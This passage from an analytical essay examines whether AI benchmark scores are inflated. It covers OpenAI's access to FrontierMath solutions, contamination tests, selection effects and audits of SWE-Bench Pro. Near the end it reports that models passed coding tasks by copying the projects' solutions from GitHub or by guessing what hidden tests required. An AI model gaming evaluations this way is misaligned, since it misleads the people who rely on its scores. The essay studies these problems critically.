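Labs seem to do something similar even with benchmarks they have no special access to. Much of their recent training is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds at a task. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that, from what he hears, every company has teams producing these tasks. He thinks the teams "take inspiration from the evals", often inadvertently, because they want good scores when the model comes out. Andrej Karpathy,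 another founding member of OpenAI who has left, writes in his December 2025 essay *2025 LLM Year in Review*, "Training on the test set is a new art form." Both men know the industry well, but they offer impressions rather than measurements.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of training on material similar to a test's questions. They trained versions of a model on the same amount of data, but varied how much of it came from Chatbot Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, which uses the same kind of questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks, so most of the gain was specific to the test. Training on imitations of FrontierMath problems might carry over better, since a model that practises hard mathematics probably learns some mathematics from it.

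### Choosing among versions of a model

Developers constantly use benchmarks to decide what to build. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes a common method in which developers train two small models on different data and use their scores to predict which data will suit a large model better. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) shows in two case studies that seemingly minor changes to the test setup can reverse such decisions. A lab with a better test therefore makes better choices, which really do improve its models.

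But choosing a version by its score also inflates the score. Suppose a lab tests 20 equally good versions of a model on 250 problems, and each version would solve 25% of an endless supply of similar problems. The standard error of each score, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 250), or about 2.7 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The highest-scoring version should therefore score about 30%, and a lab that reports only that score overstates the model's ability by about five percentage points, even though the model did get that score.

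The inflation would be smaller in practice, because versions of one model tend to solve the same problems. If the 250 problems happen to suit the model, all 20 scores rise together, and this shared rise adds nothing to the gain from picking the best version. When the errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the average gain is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). The table gives the gain in percentage points for the same test.

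| Versions tested | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 6.2 | 4.4 |

Chatbot Arena has no answer key, but it let some labs select versions in this way. Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions that Meta had tested there shortly before releasing Llama 4. The site did not require labs to publish every score. To see how much luck could affect a score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model that had both done well in internal tests scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

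Their simulation of the same effect is less useful, because the paper reports about 100 points from testing 10 versions but about 50 from testing 20, and these figures are hard to reconcile. Most of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

Developers can avoid this inflation by choosing a model version with one test and reporting its score on another. *Olmo 3* (2025), which presents an open model, describes a large set of benchmarks for making decisions and four more set aside to check whether the developers had tailored the model to the first set. In *INFUSER* (2026), researchers save a version after every five rounds of training, score each one on a fixed set of 2,000 questions, and run only the best on the final benchmarks. They acknowledge that some questions may appear in both the fixed set and the final benchmarks.

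*AutoTrainess* (2026), by contrast, gives AI agents the job of improving a model and tells them to run the real benchmark to choose the next step. After each run, the agents also summarize 15 random questions, with the correct answers and the model's responses. A lab that holds a benchmark's answers could work in the same way. These are all published research projects, however, and don't establish what OpenAI did with FrontierMath.

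### Tuning the test and studying the solutions

A lab with the answers can also find which test conditions, such as the wording of the prompt, the time allowed for reasoning, or the tools, work best without changing the model. These conditions can have a large effect on results. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems, or 5% of the set, that no other system had solved. Epoch AI thinks this is probably because it was the only system that could search the web, and some of the problems require obscure knowledge. By contrast, 32 runs of GPT-5 added only one problem that no other run had solved.

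Some of this tuning is legitimate, because it shows what a model can do when used skillfully. A lab hardly needs the answers to guess that web search will help, but it needs them to pick the best of 20 similar prompts. Part of the apparent improvement from picking that prompt will again be luck. Competitors that can't tune their models on the same problems will look worse by comparison.

The "solutions" that Epoch AI shares with OpenAI presumably include the mathematicians' arguments as well as the final answers. Researchers could compare a model's failed attempt with the mathematician's argument, identify which technique the attempt lacked, and look for training material on that technique.

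*Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* suggests that a lab could use a benchmark's problems and solutions to test a process reward model, which grades each step of another model's reasoning. The grades can steer that other model towards promising lines of argument or serve as rewards in training. Developers need to check that the grader can tell good steps from bad ones on difficult problems, and hard problems with trusted solutions are ideal for this. The post does not claim that OpenAI used FrontierMath in this way. If a lab did, its models might become better at mathematics in general, and a higher score would partly reflect that improvement.

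Finally, a lab with the answers learns its score before anyone else. It can announce a good result, withhold a bad one, or save the announcement for a product launch. A competitor without the answers would have to ask Epoch AI to grade its model's answers, and Epoch AI would then know the result too. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) counts selective reporting among the practices that often fall within current norms. Even if every announced score is accurate, the public sees a selection that favors the lab.

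### What a promise not to train would cover

The table sets out which of these uses a promise not to train would forbid, and whether an outsider could detect them.

| Use | Forbidden by the promise? | Detectable from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the questions | Yes | Often, if the model memorised many answers |
| Training on close imitations | Unclear | Rarely |
| Choosing among versions | No | Only with many new questions |
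| Tuning prompts and tools | No | Partly, by testing with other settings |
| Studying the solutions | No, unless they enter the training data | No |
| Choosing whether and when to announce | No | Only if outsiders can test the model |

OpenAI's verbal promise covered "these materials". A problem variant with new numbers is arguably different material, though training on hundreds of variants would defeat the purpose of the promise. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* asks for a written agreement that states how a lab may use a benchmark for training, validation and evaluation. Such an agreement would cover more of the cases in the table, but compliance would be no easier to check.

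The obvious check, as with HLE's private set, is to compare a model's score on the problems whose solutions the lab has with its score on the rest. Before the 2026 corrections, OpenAI had solutions to 237 problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath and lacked them for the other 53. Suppose a model could solve 25% of the problems without memorised answers, but had memorised a fifth of the 237 answers. It would score about 40% on those problems and 25% on the other 53. The 15-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, so the check would detect the memorisation more often than not.

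The same check would miss the five-point gain from picking the best of 20 versions, because the standard error on the 53 problems alone is about six points. If training on imitations made the model better at FrontierMath-style problems in general, the check would miss that too, since both scores would rise. Searching the training data for copied questions would not reveal such imitations either, and Wohnig and colleagues point out that these searches require at least some knowledge of the data, which labs rarely publish.

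A commenter on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* thought that OpenAI was probably "hill-climbing" on FrontierMath, at least indirectly. Hill-climbing means making one change after another and keeping those that raise the score. The commenter was guessing, and an OpenAI researcher has denied that FrontierMath guided the development of o1 or o3.

### Does a test on demand speed up AI development?

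In January 2025, some LessWrong users who objected to OpenAI's access to FrontierMath were less worried about inflated scores than about safety. They feared that the benchmark would help OpenAI build more capable models sooner, leaving less time to work out how to make them safe.

One commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* argued that if OpenAI could run the FrontierMath test whenever it liked, it could use the scores to guide its experiments. Machine-learning research largely consists of trying many things and seeing what works. As models approach full marks on existing tests, those tests no longer distinguish good ideas from bad ones, so researchers need harder tests. The commenter saw no problem with Epoch AI running a private test only on newly released models. Such a test would mostly tell the public how far AI has come.

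The argument is sound in general, but FrontierMath was a poor tool for some of this work. Another participant in the debate believed that most of the benefit would come from testing small models to find better designs. But when Epoch AI released the benchmark, even the best models solved no more than 2% of it. If a new design raised a small model's score from 2% to 4%, correct answers on 250 problems would rise from about five to ten, and chance could easily produce a difference that size. The benchmark would have been more useful for comparing versions of a large reasoning model such as o3, which could solve about a quarter of the problems.

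Defenders of the arrangement replied that OpenAI had other hard problems. One commenter suggested that OpenAI could also hire its own mathematicians or set aside some of its training data as a test, though the post's author doubted that the training data would work as well. These alternatives make a large acceleration unlikely, but they don't eliminate the effect, because OpenAI evidently thought Epoch AI's problems were worth paying for.

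Epoch AI's Besiroglu pointed out that labs benefit greatly from uncontaminated tests, but this does little to answer the safety objection. A clean test is valuable to a lab largely because it shows which of the lab's ideas work, which is what the objectors feared. The test has other benefits, such as publicity, but they would hardly explain why a lab needs to keep it clean.

Others thought that public knowledge of AI progress was worth some acceleration. One participant's best guess was that informing the world would do more good than the acceleration would do harm, but they could easily imagine changing their mind. They cared less about when very capable AI arrives than about how quickly it advances afterward, and doubted that FrontierMath had much effect on that speed. A critic agreed that the effect on speed was small but still thought the information was not worth an earlier arrival.

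Informing the public is a good reason to make a hard benchmark, but a weaker reason to give a lab the answers. If Epoch AI had graded OpenAI's results itself, it could still have informed the public, and OpenAI would have had fewer chances to use the test in its experiments.

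## Were OpenAI's FrontierMath scores inflated?

In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o3 scored 25.2% on FrontierMath in a test the company ran itself. Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025).

Chance can't explain the 15-point gap between the scores. The standard error is about 3.2 percentage points for the first score and 1.8 for the second, so the gap is about four times its own standard error. Epoch AI's published score was less than half of OpenAI's, which suggests that OpenAI's funding did not stop Epoch AI from reporting an unwelcome result.

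### Why did o3 score lower in April?

The two tests used different versions of the model. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had made the released o3 cheaper to run and more useful in general. Zhou had an interest in giving an innocent explanation, but independent evidence supports it. The ARC Prize Foundation found that the released o3 also did significantly worse than the December preview on its ARC-AGI reasoning tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath could not have caused a drop on another organization's benchmark.

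OpenAI may also have used more computing time, which Epoch AI lists among the possible causes. Until November 2025, Epoch AI usually limited models to 100,000 tokens per problem. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's score rose from 25% to 29% when Epoch AI allowed it ten times as many. A lab can also run a model many times on each problem and choose among its answers. OpenAI's o4-mini scored between 15% and 19% in Epoch AI's April tests, but over 20 later runs it solved 33% of the problems at least once. A method that always picked a correct answer when there was one would therefore have roughly doubled its score. If o3 behaved similarly, repeated attempts could have raised its score from 10% to about 20%, though no real method is perfect.

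Better tools may also have raised OpenAI's scores, but Epoch AI's own setup lets models run Python code, so OpenAI would have needed something more elaborate to gain much. The results for o3-mini, a smaller model, suggest that the test conditions did matter. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, which draws on OpenAI's tests, reports that o3-mini scored 32% with tools. In Epoch AI's April results, it ranked between o4-mini and o3, so it must have scored between 10% and 19%. Zhou's explanation covers o3 and does not account for the gap in o3-mini's scores.

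The problems changed too, but this can explain only part of the difference. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used the 180 problems in the November 2024 version, while the retest used 290. A score of 10% on 290 problems means about 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were among the original 180, the released o3 would have scored only 16% on those. (The 25.2% can't come from a single run on exactly 180 problems, because 45 correct answers make 25.0% and 46 make 25.6%. OpenAI may have averaged several runs.)

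Contamination could explain the high score in December, but it fits badly with the low one in April. To rise from 10% to 25.2% through memory alone, a model would need to have memorised about 17% of the answers, or 30 out of 180. It could repeat those answers with little computing time and no tools. A released version built from the same model would probably still reproduce many of them, and the April test included many problems whose solutions OpenAI held. Contamination would therefore explain both scores only if OpenAI trained the preview on the answers and the model somehow lost them before release.

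The evidence therefore suggests that OpenAI's higher score came from a different model and a more generous test, and perhaps from an easier set of problems. It doesn't rule out contamination in the preview, which Epoch AI never tested. Even if OpenAI reported its result honestly, the 25.2% led customers to expect too much from the o3 they could use.

OpenAI and Epoch AI later used a better procedure for ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI ran the model 16 times on Tiers 1 to 3, and Epoch AI graded the answers. A typical run solved 27% of the problems. Outside grading prevents a lab from marking its own work, though it can't detect memorised answers.

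### Scores with and without the solutions

A more direct test for contamination is to compare a model's scores on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its scores on the rest. Epoch AI does not appear to have published this comparison for o3, but it has for three later models. The counts for GPT-5.4 Pro on Tier 4 can be calculated from the percentages.

| Model | Problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch AI withheld them | Difference |
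|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 | +10 points |
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | −14 points |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | −32 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | −30 points |

Only the first result points towards contamination. Epoch AI says the difference is not statistically significant, and chance alone would produce a gap of at least ten points in either direction about one time in six. But this doesn't show that access had no effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +25 points, so the data are consistent with anything from no advantage to a very large one.

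On Tier 4, the models did better on the 20 problems that OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reasonably concludes from GPT-5.2 Pro's result that there is "no evidence of over-fitting", but the gap is surprisingly large. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, chance would produce a gap at least this unlikely about 3% of the time for GPT-5.2 Pro and 7% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Having the solutions to the other problems could hardly have made the models do worse on them, so the unseen problems are probably easier.

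If the withheld problems were easier than the ones OpenAI had, comparing scores on the two sets could miss some contamination. Suppose a model can solve 14 of the 20 withheld problems but only four of the 28 OpenAI had, and has memorised the answers to six more of the 28. It would score 70% on the withheld problems and 36% on the others, so the comparison would not reveal the memorised answers.

Epoch AI could largely fix this by publishing the same breakdown of scores for models from Google or Anthropic, which have neither set of solutions. If those models also did 30 points better on the withheld problems, the difference would come from the problems themselves. If they did 50 points better, OpenAI's smaller difference would look suspicious. The same comparison would help explain the ten-point gap on Tiers 1 to 3. Publishing these scores would not reveal the contents of any problem.

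The three Tier 4 results are also weaker evidence than three independent tests would be, because they use the same 48 problems and closely related models. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that any model had solved before.

After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the mathematician Joel Hass, he suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too. A memorised answer to the original would not have been enough to solve the harder version. This test covered only one problem, but other problem authors could repeat it with little effort.

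### How much contamination would the comparison reveal?

The comparison on Tiers 1 to 3 can miss a good deal of contamination because Epoch AI withheld so few solutions. If a model has the same accuracy *p* on two sets of *n*₁ and *n*₂ problems, the standard error of the difference between its scores is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

If a model's accuracy is 25%, the gap between its scores on the sets of 250 and 50 problems that Epoch AI originally planned has a standard error of 6.7 points. The gap has to reach 1.96 standard errors, or about 13 points, to be significant at the 95% level. On Tier 4, with sets of 28 and 20 problems, it has to reach about 25 points.

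The table shows what this means for a model that can solve 25% of the problems on its own and has memorised some of the 250 available answers. It assumes that the two sets are equally difficult and the memorised answers are spread evenly.

| Answers memorised | Expected gap | Rise in overall score | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7.5 points | 6.3 points | About 17% |
| 50 | 15 points | 12.5 points | About 52% |
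| 75 | 22.5 points | 18.8 points | About 86% |

A lab could therefore gain six points from memorised answers and still usually pass the test. Running the model more times would reduce random variation between runs, but would not help if the 50 withheld problems happened to be unusually hard or easy. Epoch AI would need to withhold more solutions. With 150 problems in each set, the threshold at 25% accuracy would fall from 13 points to just under ten.

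The test would have been more useful for checking the worst suspicion about o3, that most of its score came from memorization. If the preview could solve only 10% of the problems on its own and the rest of its 25.2% came from memorization, it would have scored about 28% on the 250 problems and 10% on the other 50. An 18-point gap would have shown up in the comparison about five times in six.

### How did labs without the answers score?

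Rival labs' scores offer another check. If OpenAI's models scored well mainly because OpenAI had access to the solutions, labs without that access should have struggled to match them.

| Problems | OpenAI model | Model from a lab without the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (original) | GPT-5, 29% | Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 29% |
| Tier 4 (original) | GPT-5 Pro, 13% | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, one problem fewer |
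| Tier 4 (original) | GPT-5.2 Pro, 31% | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 19% |
| Tiers 1–3 (original) | GPT-5.5 Pro, 52.4% | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 43.8% |

By October 2025 Google's model had matched OpenAI's best single run on Tiers 1 to 3. A lab could evidently score above 25% without having the answers, although Google did so ten months after OpenAI's claim for o3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also held the Tier 4 record for a time, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* in The Decoder. In May 2026 a Google system reportedly solved 48% of the original Tier 4 set, which would be 23 problems, five more than GPT-5.4 Pro solved. The two systems may have used very different amounts of computing, however.

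GPT-5.2 Pro's large lead over Gemini 3 Pro did not depend on access either. Gemini solved nine of the 48 problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved ten from the withheld 20 alone, so it would still have been slightly ahead if Epoch AI had given it no credit for the problems OpenAI had. (Technical failures meant that Epoch AI marked three of Gemini's answers wrong by default, so a perfect run might have reversed this.)

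The smaller leads are less certain. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% overall on Tiers 1 to 3 but 42% on the problems whose solutions Epoch AI withheld. If that difference came entirely from access, its true score would be a little below the 43.8% that OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports for Claude Opus 4.7. The difference may well be due to chance, but we can't tell from the public data which company had the better model on these problems.

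### Unintended shortcuts and faulty problems

A score can also overstate a model's mathematical ability when nobody has leaked an answer. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. Jay Pantone, another problem author, accepted GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to two of his problems but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Epoch AI allows web search on FrontierMath because looking up mathematical papers is legitimate, so these answers were within the rules.

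A commenter on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* doubts that a model's FrontierMath score reflects its mathematical ability. A person who could solve more than a quarter of the hardest problems would normally be a strong mathematician. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 28% on the hardest tier, almost as high as its 32% overall, but was worse at competition proofs than the commenter had been in ninth grade. All labs' models benefit from shortcuts, so this kind of inflation gives OpenAI no special advantage.

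Faulty problems mostly had the opposite effect. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. Then in May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the result of the full review, which it released on 12 June:

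| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Backlist's summary of Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose after the correction while rankings stayed broadly similar. The original scores, including OpenAI's, therefore tended to be too low.

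The "broadly similar" rankings are also weak evidence against contamination. A model that had memorised a wrong answer from the original key would have received credit for it before the correction and lost that credit afterwards. If OpenAI's models had relied heavily on memorised answers, they should have fallen behind their rivals on the corrected set. But the rankings could have stayed broadly similar even if OpenAI's models had lost several points, and not every correction changed an answer.

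Epoch AI could look for memorisation by checking whether models repeat wrong answers from its answer key. One of the public problems was misstated, and Epoch AI had stored the answer to the version its author intended. Several models gave the right answer to the problem as worded, so they had evidently worked it out. If a model instead repeated a wrong answer from the key, and that answer was a long number that no plausible mistake would produce, the model had probably memorised it. A handful of such matches would be stronger evidence than a ten-point gap between two sets of problems.

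Corrections can also introduce bias. In January 2026, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. Only OpenAI models gained credit from the corrections. Epoch AI seems to have handled this fairly, since it regraded earlier answers to one problem and, for the other, reran every model that had scored above 10%. But testers are likely to look hardest at the answers of a model that has just set a record, and with only 48 problems, each correction can change a model's score by about two percentage points.

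### GPT-6 Astra's 97.6%

By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting a score of 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). That means Astra solved all but one of the 41 private problems.

The figures for other models kept changing. OpenAI first gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8% (36 of 41 problems), lowered it to 78% (32) within about three hours, and had raised it to 83% (34) by the next day. OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol went from 34 correct answers to 33 and back. An OpenAI spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that the company had made fixes to give its best estimates. The changes briefly made Astra's lead over Anthropic look larger, but Astra's own score stayed the same.

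It is not entirely clear how many of the 41 problems OpenAI had solutions to. In its description of the corrected benchmark, Epoch AI says only that OpenAI has exclusive access to "a subset" of it. Before the correction, OpenAI had solutions to 28 of the 48 problems and had never seen the other 20. Epoch AI then removed seven problems. If the arrangement otherwise stayed the same, OpenAI had solutions to between 21 and 28 of the remaining 41, and had never seen between 13 and 20. The number of unseen problems would be lower if OpenAI saw any of them during its 2026 audit of the data with Epoch AI.

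If Astra had memorised every answer that OpenAI held, it would still have had to solve at least 12 of 13 unseen problems, or 19 of 20, to miss only one overall. Even 12 of 13 would put its true success rate on similar problems above 64% with 95% confidence. Memorisation could not explain that rate if the withheld problems really were unseen.

Anthropic's result makes this easier to believe. Fable 5.1 solved 34 of the 41 problems by OpenAI's latest count, as many as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a model could solve most of the corrected Tier 4 even though its developer had never had access to the answers. Astra solved six more, which could reflect better mathematics, more computing or some benefit from access. Comparing Astra's scores on the problems OpenAI had and the ones it did not have would no longer help to separate these explanations, because a model that misses only one problem scores almost the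 same on both sets.

Astra's score is very weak evidence about whether o3's was inflated. It makes an innocent explanation of the 2024 claim slightly more plausible, since OpenAI evidently could build models that solve such problems. But Astra came out 21 months later, so its score doesn't show how the o3 preview got its own. The preview may have solved a quarter of the problems without help from the answers, or it may have had help that later models no longer needed.

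OpenAI could still provide better evidence by giving Epoch AI the preview's original answers, if it kept them. Epoch AI now knows which solutions in its 2024 answer key were wrong. If the preview reproduced several of those wrong answers, memorisation would be the likely cause. If it gave correct answers that were marked wrong because of errors in the key, its real score would have been higher than 25.2%.

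## Which other benchmarks are made by sellers or contestants?

Scale AI, which sells data to AI labs, also made the coding test SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI recommended the test to other developers in February 2026 but withdrew its recommendation in July. OpenAI is the test's best-known critic, and it also competes on the test.

### How SWE-Bench Pro works

The original *SWE-Bench Pro* paper (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), whose authors all worked at Scale AI, describes 1,865 tasks from 41 software projects. Each task is based on two successive versions of a project's code, where the newer version fixed a bug or added a feature. A model receives the older version with a description of the change, and has to write the code for it. It solves the task if its code passes hidden tests, taken from the newer version, without breaking anything that worked before. Because the project's developers wrote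 these tests to check their own code, experts added requirements to the description so that a different but correct solution could also pass.

Scale AI published 731 of the tasks. Another 276 come from private code that it bought from start-ups, and it publishes only the scores for these. It withholds the text and answers of the remaining 858 so it can check later whether models have been tailored to the public tasks. It doesn't publish scores on these 858, as with HLE's private set.

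Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), the post that announced the benchmark in September, reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, solved 23.3% of the public tasks. The post ends with an advert that reads "Ready to break through your data bottleneck?" and offers to find the reader suitable experts. The advert may appear under all the company's posts, but here it follows low scores that the advertised product might raise.

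### SWE-bench Verified, a test built by a lab

OpenAI made the previous standard test, SWE-bench Verified, and so chose the tasks on which its own models and its rivals' would compete. The test, published in August 2024, consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects, which OpenAI selected from a larger academic benchmark after people had checked them. Announcements of new models came to routinely include scores on it, and most leading models had scored over 70%.

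A lab in that position could keep the tasks that suit its models. But OpenAI put its name on the benchmark, and others could run it. Epoch AI, for example, tests models on 484 of the 500 tasks. Critics of the benchmark complained about other things. Deng and colleagues note that 161 of the tasks require changes to only one or two lines of code, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

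OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites growing contamination and recommends SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### What OpenAI's audit found

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation on 8 July. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, classifying 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public set. A parallel review, in which five software engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's headline estimate of about 30% lies between the two.

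Many of the faults are small. In one task, the description specified a single space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the description would fail. Other tests checked so little of the requested change that an incomplete solution could pass.

The engineers saw only flagged tasks, so the audit could have missed faults in the other 445. They judged 87% of the tasks they reviewed to be broken, and including some unflagged tasks would have shown whether they were too strict. OpenAI also doesn't name the models whose attempts the filter analyzed. If they were mainly its own, the filter would have been best at finding tasks that were unfair to OpenAI's models.

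OpenAI notes that top scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but these figures are not directly comparable. GPT-5 scored 23.3% at launch, while the test's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, now gives it 41.8% with high reasoning effort. Different settings alone could therefore explain about a third of the rise. The 80.3% doesn't appear on the leaderboard. Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro*, a weak source, lists it as a developer's own result for Claude Fable 5, which would mean that a rival of OpenAI held the record.

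A score of 80.3%, or 587 solved tasks, is also surprisingly high for a test with so many broken tasks. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers thought that tests checking too little were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, and a model could pass those with an incomplete solution. The model must have passed at least 36 other broken tasks some other way. It may have guessed what the hidden tests required, reproduced the project's real code from its training data, or looked that code up.

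Models could look up solutions because the projects' later code is on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that before Scale AI cut off network access, one leading model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model passed only 237 of those tasks.

### Can a contestant audit its own test?

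OpenAI had a good reason to want SWE-Bench Pro gone. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI's coding tool Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro but between 64 and 84 on other tests. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its coding index in mid-June because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories. The replacement raised Codex's score on the index from 65 to 76, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, on 73. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* adds that OpenAI's audit came out in the same week as its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

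This interest probably influenced which test OpenAI audited, and when, more than what it found. A lab has less reason to look for faults in a test it is winning, but anyone can open a public task and check whether the hidden test demands two spaces. A contestant is also well placed to find such faults, because it has many failed attempts to study and wants to know which ones weren't its model's fault. OpenAI had to retract its earlier advice, and it didn't propose a replacement of its own.

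Others had found similar problems before OpenAI did. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post published the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, reported a check of 100 random tasks. One task involved a function that should report whether a value is missing from a list. The project's developers had originally written it with the logic reversed and fixed it later, but the benchmark used the tests from before the fix, so a model that wrote the function correctly would fail. A commenter later audited all the tasks and judged 15–24% of them unsolvable, then reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

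In May 2026 a company called Datacurve compared SWE-Bench Pro with its own new test, DeepSWE. A language model judged whether solutions to 30 random tasks from each test really worked, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), which reuses SWE-Bench Pro tasks in its own benchmark, also used a language model, but to score the quality of each task's tests.

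| Who checked | Public tasks checked | Result | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong commenter | All 731 | 15–24% unsolvable | None known |
| Datacurve | 30 at random | Correct solutions rejected 24% of the time, wrong ones accepted 8.5% of the time | Makes a rival test |
| OpenAI | 286 flagged from 731 | 27–34% of the full set broken | Competes on the test |
| *SWEPatchTest* | All 731 | 37% below its quality threshold | Reuses the tasks |
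| Dan and colleagues | All 731 | 66% repaired or removed | Mostly Scale AI staff |

The percentages measure different things, and they may share some errors because language models did much of the checking. But people with quite different interests all found serious faults in a substantial minority of the tasks, so OpenAI's 30% is not an outlier.

Datacurve reported that its own test did far better, rejecting 1.1% of correct solutions and accepting 0.3% of wrong ones. *SWEPatchTest* supports the comparison, since its quality check kept 110 of 113 DeepSWE tasks. However, *Veritas* (2026) found that in 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks, the reference solution still got full marks with one piece removed. Some of those pieces may not have mattered, and models may rarely leave out just one piece. Datacurve was probably right that its test was better, but it probably overstated how good the test was.

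### Scale AI's revision

Scale AI does not appear to have answered OpenAI's audit directly. The closest thing to a reply is the revised benchmark of October 2026, by nine people at Scale AI and two at Reflection AI, another AI company. Dan and colleagues mention OpenAI's 30% figure only in passing, while discussing another team's repairs. They explain that stronger models run into faults that earlier ones never reached. This is true of some faults, but seven months earlier the LessWrong post had reported others that were found just by having a model read the tasks.

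Twenty-three contracted engineers spent 404 hours on the revision. When one of them changed an instruction to fix a fault, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution had to solve the task using the new instruction. The engineers repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642.

The figure of 480 repaired or discarded tasks overstates how bad the original set was, because 228 of the repairs mainly adjusted the grading setup. Another 21 changes, classed as "miscellaneous", mostly fixed no confirmed fault. Excluding both groups leaves 231 tasks, or 32% of the original set, which is close to OpenAI's estimate. Some of those 231 needed only a short clarification.

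Most of the faults made the test harder than it should have been, which lowered scores, as with HLE. Dan and colleagues classify 403 tasks as having faults that could cause a correct solution to fail, and only 56 as having faults that made them too easy. Nothing suggests that Scale AI introduced the faults on purpose, and it paid to remove them.

The repairs may have helped some models more than others. To find faults, the team ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on every task and looked for reasonable solutions that the tests had rejected. Faults that affected those two models were therefore more likely to be found than faults that affected only Google's, for example. This check would favour the models used in it, whereas HLE's filter put the models it used at a disadvantage. The effect is probably small, because the check flagged only 54 tasks. Opus 5 now ranks first with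 99.4%, but GPT-5.6 Sol is only sixth with 95.5%.

The paper has an ethics statement about software licences and the engineers' personal data. It has no declaration of interests, so it contains no disclosure about Scale AI's customers or Meta's stake in the company.

### A Meta model in first place

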